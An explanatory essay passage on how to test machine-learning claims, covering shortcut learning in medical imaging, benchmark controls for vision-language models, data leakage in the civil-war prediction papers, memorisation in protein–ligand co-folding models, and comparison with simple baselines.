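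The larger practical problem is poor images. ARDA could not grade 20.9% of all photographs and 32.5% of those from people over 60. Chen and Chen (2026), in *From validation to public health impact*, cite a pooled analysis of 34 real-world studies that found 94% sensitivity and 89% specificity, but only for gradable images. They consider the diagnostic evidence broadly credible but find much less evidence that screening with AI saves sight. Saving sight also requires patients to attend screening, accept referral and get treatment.

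Adoption is uneven. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites a report by the maker of IDx-DR that over 1,000 clinics use it. However, Brant and colleagues cite only 3,440 recorded uses of the US billing code for such screening from 2019 to 2023, in a database covering 107 million patients. Scotland has used a program with hand-written rules since 2011, so part of the job did not need machine learning. *First-of-Its-Kind Platform Evaluates AI Fairness and Accuracy in Diabetic Eye Disease Screening*, in Ophthalmology Breaking News, reports that several commercial systems compared in England detected 95.8% to 99.5% of the most advanced cases, with consistent results across ethnic groups. The UK National Screening Committee still did not recommend automated grading in May 2026, when it opened a consultation on newer evidence (UK NSC, 2026).

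### Models that recognised the hospital

Chest X-rays contain real signs of pneumonia, which radiologists use every day, but a model can score well by using something else in the image, such as signs of which hospital it came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. A network trained to identify where an X-ray was taken was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each.

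On such data, a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient does very well. Let a be the share of pneumonia pictures that came from Mount Sinai (91.5%) and b the share of all other pictures that did (20.1%). The rule's c-statistic is then

½(1 + a − b) ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model scored an AUC of 0.931 on pooled data from two hospitals, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone, 0.733 on NIH patients alone, and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Readers judging a model built on pooled data therefore need its score within each hospital.

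Lower scores elsewhere could have other causes, so the researchers also built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied its training data. When the rates differed tenfold, its score at those hospitals rose, but its Indiana score did not.

Many COVID-19 models had a more extreme version of this fault. Their developers took positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. They then swapped the small left/right markers between a positive and a negative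 X-ray. The swap cut the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the positive X-ray by a factor of about 280, far more than swapping random patches of the same size.

Even a model trained on a second collection, whose images all came from one region of Spain, performed much worse on outside data. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that an outside test can miss a shortcut that exists in both the training data and the outside data. If men are more likely to have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model that recognises men will keep some of its score without detecting any disease.

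Researchers can look for a suspected shortcut before they train the real model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to respond to one property of an image, such as sharpness. If a network that responds to sharpness can separate positive from negative cases, the two groups differ in sharpness. This happened with COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not with three collections that medical professionals had assembled.

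### Beer, refried beans and knees

Hill and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays alone whether people drank beer or ate refried beans, a deliberately absurd task. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports c-statistics of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

These scores are possible because a knee X-ray contains clues to a person's sex, age and build, and to the clinic and the machine, any of which may be correlated with diet. They don't show that beer changes the knee. Removing the clues one at a time helped little. In Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, Hill explains that a model kept from using one clue will learn another that it had not used before. The networks could even learn to predict the year someone took the X-ray.

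In the experiment, a model scored 0.73 at predicting a dietary habit that leaves no known mark on bone, so a similarly weak score for a newly proposed sign of disease is poor evidence of a biological link.

### Sex from the eye and race from the chest

Some surprising predictions hold up much better. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could tell a person's sex from a retinal photograph with a c-statistic of 0.97, which eye doctors had not known was possible. Most of their test pictures came from UK Biobank, a large health study that photographs men and women with the same equipment, so shortcuts like the COVID-19 ones were unlikely. Korot and colleagues (2021) repeated the result with a different network. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% at an outside hospital, where it did worse on eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of sharp vision (69.4%), than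 on healthy eyes (85.4%). This suggests that some of the information is in the anatomy around the fovea. The image does contain information about sex, but predicting it has little practical use because doctors can ask the patient.

Race is harder to interpret. Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race and obtained c-statistics of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, including X-rays from outside hospitals. They then tested the obvious explanations. Body-mass index alone gave 0.55 and the pattern of diseases gave 0.61, both far too low to explain the networks' accuracy. Hiding parts of the image did not remove the signal. Filtering out the coarse or the fine detail did not remove it either, even when the result no longer looked like an X-ray to a radiologist.

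The narrow claim, that these images contain information about recorded race, is therefore well supported, but it doesn't imply that the networks have found a biological essence of race in the chest. Race is a social category that correlates with ancestry, place, income and treatment, and hospitals may image different groups in different ways. William Lotter (2024) found that settings for taking and processing the X-rays accounted for part of the effect. For photographs of the eye, a much simpler quantity may be enough to predict ethnicity. *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging* describes a score that is just the average colour of the retina behind its vessels. A network would have to predict ethnicity more accurately than that score does before anyone credited it with detecting something subtler.

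These hidden traits can also act as shortcuts in ordinary diagnosis. *RoentMod* gives the example of an enlarged heart, which is more common in older people. A model that estimates age from the X-ray can raise its score by flagging older patients more often than younger ones, but it will then miss young patients who have the condition.

### Character and orientation from faces

Physiognomy is the old belief that a face reveals its owner's character. It made a good deal of racism seem scientific before scientists abandoned it, and critics say that machine learning has revived it. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang reported that a network could separate identity photographs of 730 Chinese men labelled as criminals from those of 1,126 other men with almost 90% accuracy. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov pointed out in *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (2017) that the two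 groups of photographs came from different sources, and that in the printed examples the non-criminals wore white collars and seemed to smile slightly. Wu and Zhang answered that their study was academic and that they had never proposed it for policing, which does not address the difference in sources.

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski's study of sexual orientation (2018) was more careful. Given one dating-site photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, their model picked the gay man 81% of the time, compared with 61% for human judges. For women, the figures were 71% and 54%. Wang and Kosinski suggested that hormones before birth might shape both faces and orientation. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell then surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that the answers to seven yes-or-no questions about such things as eyeshadow, hair length and glasses were enough to identify the lesbian in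 a pair of women 70% of the time.

Wang and Kosinski defended their work as a warning about privacy. They agreed that physiognomy deserved its bad name, but argued that early physiognomists' failures don't prove that faces contain no information. They are right about that, and a later replication by John Leuner (2019) also found a signal. His model was right for 68% of pairs of men and 77% of pairs of women. When he blurred the pictures so heavily that little more than colour and brightness remained, it was still right for 63% and 72%. Most of the signal therefore did not depend on the fine shape of the face, so these photographs give the hormone theory little support.

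Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) later controlled for grooming in a study of political views. They photographed 591 people in a laboratory with neutral faces, tied-back hair, black T-shirts and no make-up or jewellery. After adjustment for age, sex and ethnicity, the algorithm's predictions correlated with political orientation at about 0.22, or roughly 5% of the variation. Human raters did about as well, at 0.21. A weak signal therefore remained under better controls, but it is far too weak for judging any individual.

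Even with its stronger results, the model would misidentify many people if someone used it to screen a population. In Wang and Kosinski's illustration, 70 of 1,000 men are gay. The model uses five photographs of each man to pick the 100 most likely to be gay, and it is wrong about 53 of them. In a country that punishes homosexuality, men wrongly identified as gay could be in as much danger as those identified correctly.

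### Hide part of the image, or exchange it

The quickest way to find out whether a model uses the relevant part of an image is to cover that part. A tester covers the lungs in every chest X-ray, trains and tests the model on what remains, and compares the score with the one from the full images. A high score without the lungs points to a shortcut. The tester should also try covering an equal area elsewhere, because a black patch can disturb a model wherever it falls. The patch over the lungs should not follow their edges, since that would still reveal their shape.

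This control can miss shortcuts inside the relevant region. *Mask of Truth* reports strong evidence of shortcuts when parts of chest X-rays were hidden, but no sign of them in the glaucoma scores. It also warns that a model can respond to the right region while using the wrong feature in it.

A stronger control is to keep the question the same and replace the whole image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a given abnormality was present. Most were vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. Whenever a system answered correctly, they asked the same question with another patient's X-ray, once where the correct answer stayed the same and once where it was reversed. A system that reads X-rays perfectly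 would always keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

| System | Changed when the correct answer stayed the same | Changed when the correct answer was the opposite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only model | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 points |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 points |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed. The image-only model and three of the vision-language models did use the X-ray, but even the best of them kept about 40% of its answers when the correct answer was reversed. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

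### Take the image away

If a model answers well without the picture, its score is weak evidence of how well it reads pictures. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six image and video benchmarks when they received only the questions. The models often described the missing picture in detail. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a large chest X-ray benchmark. It beat every leading image model they compared it with on questions held back for testing, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

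The 70% to 80% figure should be corrected for guessing. On one medical benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with the images and about 44% without them, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 20%. Subtracting that from both scores leaves 45.5 points with the images and about 24 without them, so the model kept about half of its above-chance accuracy, which is still a serious fault in a test of vision.

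Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image, but this also deletes questions that a model answered by luck. The method removed about three quarters of the questions from three benchmarks. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of questions, so many of the deleted questions may have needed the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that 46% of 4,751 questions were answered correctly without the image by at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and some of those answers may also have been lucky. Repeating each question several times, with the options in a different order, would separate lucky guesses from answers based on real clues.

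Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions from specialist examinations for doctors in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* and found that they beat chance from the answer options alone, without the image or the question. The wording of the control prompt also matters, because GPT-5.1 did worse when told that the image was missing and asked to guess. A tester who announces the missing image may therefore underestimate how well a model can do without it.

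People also interpret similar results in opposite ways. *OpenMedReason* (2026) presents a fall in accuracy of roughly 25% with blank images as evidence that its benchmark depends on the pictures. If that is a relative fall, the models kept about three quarters of their accuracy, similar to the results that alarmed Asadi and colleagues. A benchmark's makers should therefore publish the score with images, the score without them, and the score from guessing side by side.

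A model's confidence cannot replace this control. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) describes a test on 60 Italian medical examination questions in which a model had to defend its diagnoses against a made-up expert consensus. It abandoned 94.4% of the diagnoses it had made with the real image and 98.1% of those it had made with a blank one. The difference is too small to tell the two kinds of diagnosis apart.

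### Feed it noise

Pure noise contains no answer, so any structure in the output must come from the method. A famous example comes from electron microscopy, where researchers find a molecule's shape by taking many thousands of extremely noisy pictures of copies of it, lining the pictures up with a template, and averaging them. *Einstein from Noise* (2024) analyses what happens when the pictures are nothing but noise and the template is a photograph of Albert Einstein. A program shifts each picture to the position where it best matches the photograph, then averages the shifted pictures, and Einstein's face appears in the average.

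A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each picture has 10,000 pixels of independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and scale the template so that its match with noise at any one position is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the program tries 1,000 positions that behave independently, the best match averages about 3.2. Every picture therefore contributes about 3.2 units of Einstein, which averaging can't remove, while the rest of the noise shrinks as the number of pictures N grows. The correlation between the average and the template is about

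r = 3.2 / √(3.2² + 10,000/N)

This gives 0.30 for 100 pictures, 0.71 for 1,000 and 0.95 for 10,000. The false face becomes clearer with more data, which a researcher would normally take as a good sign.

A related fault can arise earlier, when a program searches large noisy images for patches that might contain a molecule. *Structure from Noise* (2025) shows that keeping the patches that best match a template can by itself produce a false structure from pure noise. In 2013 Richard Henderson and other microscopists argued that a published structure of an HIV protein had come from noise in this way, which its authors disputed. Researchers can check for this fault by running the whole procedure on noise with the same template and settings, and then on the real data with a different template. A real molecule should look the same whichever template is used.

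Noise is a less informative test of a trained classifier. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with one noise image, and then with one photograph of a cat. The image-only model reported the abnormality in 76.6% of cases for the noise and 84.0% for the cat, although its answers had followed the real X-rays better than any other system's. Its response to noise shows how it handles an input unlike anything in its training data, which a clinic needs to know because cameras fail and staff upload the wrong file. That response doesn't show that the model ignores real images.

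### Change the scanner

The clearest test for a scanner shortcut is to image the same people on two machines in quick succession. Their bodies will hardly have changed, so a consistent difference in the model's output comes from the machine or its settings. This is easy with retinal cameras but harder with X-rays, because the second image exposes people to more radiation. Researchers can instead compare sick and healthy people imaged on the same scanner, as in the hip-fracture example from Van Calster and colleagues.

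Keeping the shortcut out of the data is better still. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative cases. The hospital an image came from is then a much weaker predictor of the diagnosis, especially if all the hospitals have similar proportions of positive cases.

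### Randomise the weights before trusting a heat map

Developers often defend an image model with a saliency map, a coloured overlay that marks the pixels that most influenced the output. A bright patch over the lungs looks like proof that the model used the lungs. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested the maps themselves. They drew a trained network's map for an image, then replaced the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the map after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains what the network learned should change beyond recognition.

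Some popular methods failed. Maps from guided backpropagation, for instance, stayed almost the same, because they mostly traced the edges of objects, as an edge detector would. Plain gradient maps and maps from a method called Grad-CAM did change. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which had no real connection to the images for the networks to learn. Some methods again produced much the same maps as they did for networks trained on the correct labels.

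A map that passes both tests depends on what the network learned, but it shows only where the network is sensitive, not whether it responds to diseased tissue or to the sharpness of the picture at that spot. DeGrave and colleagues therefore used their maps to decide what to suspect. The maps highlighted the side markers, and the evidence came from exchanging the markers and measuring the change. Hill and colleagues' networks also had saliency maps, which marked the parts of the knee that supposedly revealed who avoided refried beans.

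## Was the model tested on data it had not seen?

A model can use the right part of an image and still get an inflated score if the test cases were not new to it. Organisers of a prediction contest keep the test answers secret until the end, but a scientist usually has the whole dataset from the first day, so keeping the test data out of every step takes discipline. Failures to do so are known as leakage, which Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) sorted into eight types in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*.

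| Group | Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No clean separation of training and test data | No test set | The score comes from the training cases |
| | Joint preparation | Researchers fill gaps or balance classes before splitting the data |
| | Joint feature selection | Test cases help decide which features the model uses |
| | Duplicates | The same case is in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | Stand-in for the answer | An input would not exist, or would give the answer away, in real use |
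| Test set does not represent the question | Time | The model learns from data later than the cases it predicts |
| | Dependence | Test cases are close relatives of training cases |
| | Biased sampling | The test set leaves out places or cases that the claim covers |

Studies of premature birth show how preparing training and test data together can go wrong. Such births are rare, so researchers often balance the data by oversampling, which adds copies or blends of the rare cases. Kapoor and colleagues cite 21 papers that did this before splitting the data. Versions of the same birth could then end up in both the training and test sets, so a model could score well by matching test cases to ones it had trained on.

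Hospitals across the United States used a model built by Epic, a health-software company, to predict sepsis. One of its inputs was an illegitimate feature, whether the patient had been prescribed antibiotics. Doctors typically prescribe antibiotics after diagnosing sepsis, so the model was partly using the doctor's diagnosis to make its prediction. No program can reliably find such features, because someone has to know when and why each entry is added to the record.

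For the last group, Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of autism detection that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Earlier writers did not count biased sampling as leakage, because no information passes from the test data to the model. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it inflates scores in the same way, so their counts of affected papers are based on a broad definition of leakage.

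### How pure noise can predict cancer

*The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, gives an example with 50 patients in two equal classes and 5,000 features. The features are random numbers unrelated to the classes, so any model will be wrong about half of new patients. An analyst uses all 50 patients to pick the 100 features that best match the classes, and then estimates the error by cross-validation. In cross-validation, the analyst splits the patients into groups, called folds, trains the model on all but one fold, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until every fold has been used for testing. The estimated error averages 3%.

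The reason is easiest to see if each feature is a coin flip for each patient, with heads meaning cancer. On average, a feature matches 25 of the 50 diagnoses, but the 100 best-matching features of the 5,000 match about 67% of them by chance. For a typical patient, about 67 of those 100 features are correct, so a majority vote is nearly always right. This holds for patients in the left-out fold too, because their diagnoses helped to choose the features. For a new patient, each feature is right half the time, so the majority vote is no better than chance.

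To fix this, the analyst chooses the features again in each round. With five folds of ten, the analyst sets ten patients aside, picks the best 100 features using the other 40, trains the model, and only then tests it on the ten. The chosen features still match about 69% of the 40 diagnoses by luck, but they match only half of the ten, so the estimated error returns to about 50%. Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation* explains that this applies to every step that uses the data, not just fitting the model.

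Researchers can be tempted to choose features before setting test data aside. *A Case Study*, part of an online textbook, describes a researcher with 150 samples and about 10,000 predictors who wanted at least 80% accuracy. The best cross-validated accuracy was just under 60%. With that many predictors, choosing the best ones on all 150 samples before cross-validation could easily have produced 80% accuracy from noise. AI Snake Oil describes the habit behind such mistakes. Researchers whose model does badly assume there is an error and keep adjusting the model, but they tend to believe a good score when they should be checking for leakage.

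### The civil-war papers

Several political scientists reported that complex models could predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. One such model, the random forest, combines many decision trees. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers that predicted civil war, used separate training and test data, and shared all their code and data. Four claimed that complex models were better: Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), Wang (2019), and Kaufman and colleagues (2019). All four appeared in leading journals, and Kapoor and Narayanan found errors only in those four.

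*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), the preprint of their study, gives the scores before and after correction. The figures below are for the best model of each kind. All are c-statistics except those of Kaufman and colleagues, which are accuracies.

| Paper | Complex model, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, reported | Logistic regression, corrected |
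|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 99.0% | 97.4% | 98.7% | 97.2% |

After correction, logistic regression did better in the first two papers and almost as well in the others. On Kaufman and colleagues' data, a rule that predicted the same outcome as the year before was right 97.5% of the time, slightly more often than either model.

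The first paper mishandled missing data. More than 95% of the values in its test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values there. Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps in the training and test sets together, using a program that took the outcome, war or peace, as an input, so the filled-in values carried information about the outcome the models were meant to predict. For agricultural exports as a share of the economy, the real values for war and peace overlapped considerably, but the filled-in ones did not overlap at all. A random forest can learn that peace goes with one narrow band of values, while logistic regression can only learn that war becomes more or less likely as a value rises. The random forest therefore gained more from the leak.

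Kapoor and Narayanan confirmed the effect with simulated data, in which average national income differed between war and peace by one standard deviation. No model can be right more than about 69% of the time on such data, and deleting values should make prediction harder. But when they filled the gaps using Muchlinski and colleagues' method, the measured accuracy rose as more values were deleted.

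Colaresi and Mahmood reused the filled-in training data from the first paper, and so did Wang. Kaufman and colleagues made a different mistake: they gave their models variables that contained the answer, such as other researchers' counts of ongoing civil wars.

These corrections remove the evidence that complex models were better, but they don't rule out that one could be. The corrected scores for the first paper are particularly uncertain because nearly all the values in its test set are still missing, and Kapoor and Narayanan don't endorse using that test set. Scores are also uncertain because civil wars are rare. Blair and Sambanis (2020), another of the 12 papers, had only 11 outbreaks in its test data, so the 95% interval around its score of 0.85 was wide, from 0.66 to 0.95. Nine of the 12 papers compared models without reporting any measure of uncertainty.

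### How common leakage is

In a 2023 article, Kapoor and Narayanan used 22 earlier reviews to count 294 papers affected by data leakage in 17 fields. In 2024, *AI Snake Oil* put the total at about 650 papers in 30 fields. The exact figure, 648, comes from a running table on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page, which Kapoor and Narayanan last updated in May 2024. The page showed no later count in July 2026.

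These totals depend on how hard researchers in each field have looked for faults. Most of the fields in the table are medical, which may only mean that medical researchers check one another's work more often. A rate would be more useful than a total, and 20 of the reviews in the table give the number of papers they examined. Together they found faults in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. The share ranged from 18 of 122 in one review of brain imaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. Reviewers probably chose subjects where they suspected trouble, so 55% is likely too high for science as a whole. But most reviewers read only the papers, not the code, so they will have missed some faults.

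A fault of this kind means that the evidence for a paper's conclusion is weaker than it looked, or that the conclusion holds for fewer cases, but it doesn't make the conclusion false. According to the Princeton page, it isn't a sign of carelessness. Narayanan admits there to several such faults in his own work and expects more.

### Near-copies

A program can find exact duplicates by comparing files, but near-copies are harder to find and are common in scientific data. Suppose a hospital has five tissue slides from each patient and puts a random 20% of all slides in the test set. Each test slide then has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) of having at least one other slide from the same patient in the training set. A model meant to detect a mutation from the look of the tissue can instead recognise the patient. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a published study with this fault.

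Maps have the same problem, because soil, rainfall and vegetation usually change little from one cell to the next. If a random 20% of cells form the test set, only about one test cell in 400,000 has no neighbour in the training set. A model can then score well by copying values from neighbouring cells, which won't help in a region that nobody has surveyed. Proteins in the same family descend from a common ancestor and often have similar functions, so a random split also lets a model predict a protein's function from relatives in the training set.

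A random split of a long record is a poor test of a model that claims to forecast, because it trains the model on years after some of the ones it has to predict. Wang's civil-war paper used random splits. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained the corrected models on the years before 1988 and tested them on the rest, the best complex model's score fell from 0.82 to 0.77, while the best logistic regression scored 0.80.

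The remedy is to hold out whole blocks of related data for testing, such as every slide from a patient, every protein in a family, a whole region, or the most recent years. The right block depends on the claim. A random split is a fair test of a model that fills gaps between existing weather stations, because the model will also have data from nearby stations when it is used, but it would mislead readers if the claim were about another continent. Sometimes nobody knows how the cases are related, which Kapoor and Narayanan treat as an open research problem.

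### Remembered poses in drug design

Many drugs work by binding to a pocket on a protein. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, take a protein's sequence and a small molecule, called the ligand, and predict the shape of the two together. They learn from a public archive of measured structures, which contains many variations on the same pocket and ligand, so a structure published after a model's training cutoff can still be nearly identical to one the model was trained on.

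In 2025 Škrinjar and colleagues introduced Runs N' Poses, a test of about 2,600 complexes published after the training cut-off of the models they examined. They sorted the complexes by similarity to the training data. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) explains that the usual measures of similarity were not enough because they compare protein sequences and the ligands' chemical make-up, but not how the ligand sits in the protein. Runs N' Poses therefore counts a training complex as similar if it has a similar pocket with the ligand in a similar position. The models' accuracy fell sharply as this similarity decreased.

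A model's average score can mislead a drug designer when the test mixes complexes similar to the training data with unfamiliar ones. Suppose 80% of the test complexes are familiar, and the model gets 80% of those right but only 20% of the unfamiliar ones. Its overall score is 68%, more than three times its accuracy on a new kind of target. The model is still useful to a chemist modifying a known drug in a known binding pocket.

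Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered proteins to test whether models that predict where a ligand binds had memorised the answers. They replaced the amino acids lining a binding site with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of what held the ligand there. The models still tended to put the ligand in its old place. A ligand might stay in an emptied pocket, so they also filled the site with a bulky amino acid that left no room for it. The models still tended to put the ligand there, sometimes with atoms overlapping. This is stronger evidence of memorisation than a drop in accuracy on unfamiliar complexes, which might just be harder to predict.

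What a model memorises may depend on the task. *MIRAGE: Measuring Interpolation and Redundancy in Affinity GEneralization* (2026), which is unrelated to the *Mirage* study of image models, examines predictions of how tightly a ligand binds to a protein. Accuracy depended on whether the protein's family was represented in the training data. Once that was taken into account, similarity between ligands made no significant difference. A test that uses new ligands but familiar protein families would therefore miss this kind of memorisation.

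A date cut-off is still useful. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026), for example, compares ways of steering a co-folding model on 186 Runs N' Poses complexes that postdate the model's training cut-off. Similarity between test complexes and training data matters less in this comparison because every method starts from the same model. To support a claim about new targets, developers should also report accuracy at each level of similarity.

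### Language models and published answers

Language models learn from large collections of text, much of it from the web, where test questions often appear with their answers. A high score on an old public test may therefore be partly recall. A model that correctly predicts an experiment's result may also be recalling it if the result was published before the model's training data ends. Even careful filtering can fail, as it did for the model of pre-1931 text whose output included facts about the Second World War.

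Researchers can measure the effect of leaked test questions by writing new ones of the same kind. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 1,000 school arithmetic problems to match a well-known public set. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. A score on a leaked test therefore can't establish that a model has the skill, though the model may still have it.

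Outsiders rarely know exactly what text a commercial model was trained on, so they can't check whether it included the test questions. The best safeguard is to test the model on unpublished problems, and the next best is to use problems written after its training data ends. The second safeguard fails if the model can search the web during the test, because it may find the answers online.

### What checklists can catch

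Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers publish a model info sheet, a form with 21 questions, alongside their results. The answers must explain how the test data stayed out of training, why each feature is legitimate, and why the test set matches the scientific claim. REFORMS is a broader checklist, with only three of its 32 items on leakage. The others cover topics such as the study's goals, code, data quality, baselines and uncertainty.

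A reader can ask some of the same questions about an ordinary paper. Did the researchers split the data before they filled gaps, balanced the classes and chose features? Did they keep all of each patient's images in the same set? Would every input be available when the model has to make its prediction? If the answers aren't in the paper, the model may still be sound, but there is little reason to trust its exact score.

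According to the Princeton page, nobody could have found the civil-war errors by reading the papers alone. Two published critiques of Muchlinski and colleagues' paper missed the filled-in answers, and the researchers missed them too in the revised code they released in response. Kapoor and Narayanan report that their info sheets would have exposed all four errors. But they already knew the errors, and a researcher who doesn't realise that a gap-filling program uses the outcome could complete the form in good faith and get it wrong. A simpler item in REFORMS, the percentage of missing data, might have helped more. Muchlinski and colleagues' paper did not report that percentage, and a figure above 95% would have alarmed most readers.

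Anyone with the code and data can also test for leakage by shuffling the outcomes at random and rerunning the whole procedure. The score should fall to chance. If it doesn't, the procedure is leaking information, as it would in the noise example. This test won't catch an illegitimate feature or two slides from the same patient, because shuffling also breaks their links to the outcome.

The code and data are often hard to get. Kapoor and colleagues cite a check of 1,792 biomedical papers whose researchers had promised to share data on request. The researchers did not share it for 1,669 of the papers. Even when researchers are willing to share, reproducing their results can be difficult. The editors of a special journal issue on the Fragile Families Challenge spent 13 months trying to reproduce its 12 papers from the original code and data, and succeeded with seven.

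There is little direct evidence that either checklist improves research. The article introducing REFORMS doesn't test its effect. The closest evidence it cites is from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where about half of submitted papers included code and data in 2018. In 2019 the organisers introduced a checklist that recommended including both, and the share rose above 75%. Sharing may have been rising anyway, and research with shared code can still have data leakage. AI Snake Oil reports that researchers have used the leakage article to document their own models and to look for faults in published work, but its authors expect checklists to achieve little unless scientists also become more sceptical of good results.

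## Does it beat a good simple method?

Even a score from a clean test means little without another method's score on the same cases. Comparing the model with a trivial predictor shows whether it learned anything, and comparing it with a well-tuned simple model, such as a logistic regression on a few measurements, shows whether the task needed a complicated one. Where scientists already have a good method, they also need to know whether the new one is more accurate for the same cost or equally accurate for less.

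Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, defined a trivial predictor for each of 36 published tasks. On a task about how chemicals change gene activity, the trivial predictor's answers correlated with the measurements at 0.86, and those of the published deep-learning model (a neural network with many layers) at 0.97. Anyone who saw only the 0.97 would greatly overestimate what the network added. A trivial predictor's score depends on the choice of test cases. Sun, Zhu and Chen, in *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, found that a majority vote for each gene was right 62% to 80% of the time on curated tests of gene responses, but did far worse on the unfiltered data.

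### Aftershocks and a model with two parameters

In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a network to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. It had 13,451 parameters (adjustable numbers) and a c-statistic of 0.85. The usual criterion, based on how the earthquake changes stress in the surrounding rock, scored only 0.58, so the network looked like a large advance.

A year later, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo also reached 0.85 with a two-parameter logistic regression based on how far the fault had slipped and how far each place was from the fault. On this test, the network did no better than a rule that aftershocks are more likely close to a fault that has slipped a long way. The network's large lead had come from comparing it with a weak baseline.

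DeVries and colleagues had themselves reported that a few simple measures of stress each accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the network's predictions. The network therefore led them to better criteria than the usual one, but forecasters can apply those criteria without it.

### Simple baseline strength

Reviewers rarely have time to build a baseline for each paper they read, so Ellington and colleagues tested whether a language model could do it. They took 36 prediction tasks in eight fields from open-access papers published between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Each paper presented a deep-learning model. For each task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made five separate attempts to write a program that would learn from the training data. Each program could run for 30 minutes on four processor cores, without internet access or pretrained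 networks, and could not access the test answers.

Ellington and colleagues measured simple baseline strength, the share of the deep model's lead over the trivial predictor that the baseline recovers:

strength = (baseline − trivial) / (deep model − trivial)

If the trivial predictor scores 0.50, the deep model 0.90 and the baseline 0.88, the baseline's strength is (0.88 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.95. A strength of 1 means that the baseline scores the same as the deep model.

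The median strength across the 36 tasks was 95.5%, and the baseline matched or beat the published model on 12 of them. The mean was lower, at 85.7%, because six tasks had a strength below 50%. In all six, the input was a raw sequence, a molecular structure or a set of atomic coordinates, and deep networks are often good at finding patterns in such data. But the baseline came close to the deep model on several other tasks with these kinds of input.

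These baselines are "simple" only in a loose sense. Of the 157 programs that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that adds up many small decision trees, and 47 used a library for neural networks. The result is therefore evidence that a model built in one attempt often does nearly as well as the published one, but not that neural networks add nothing.

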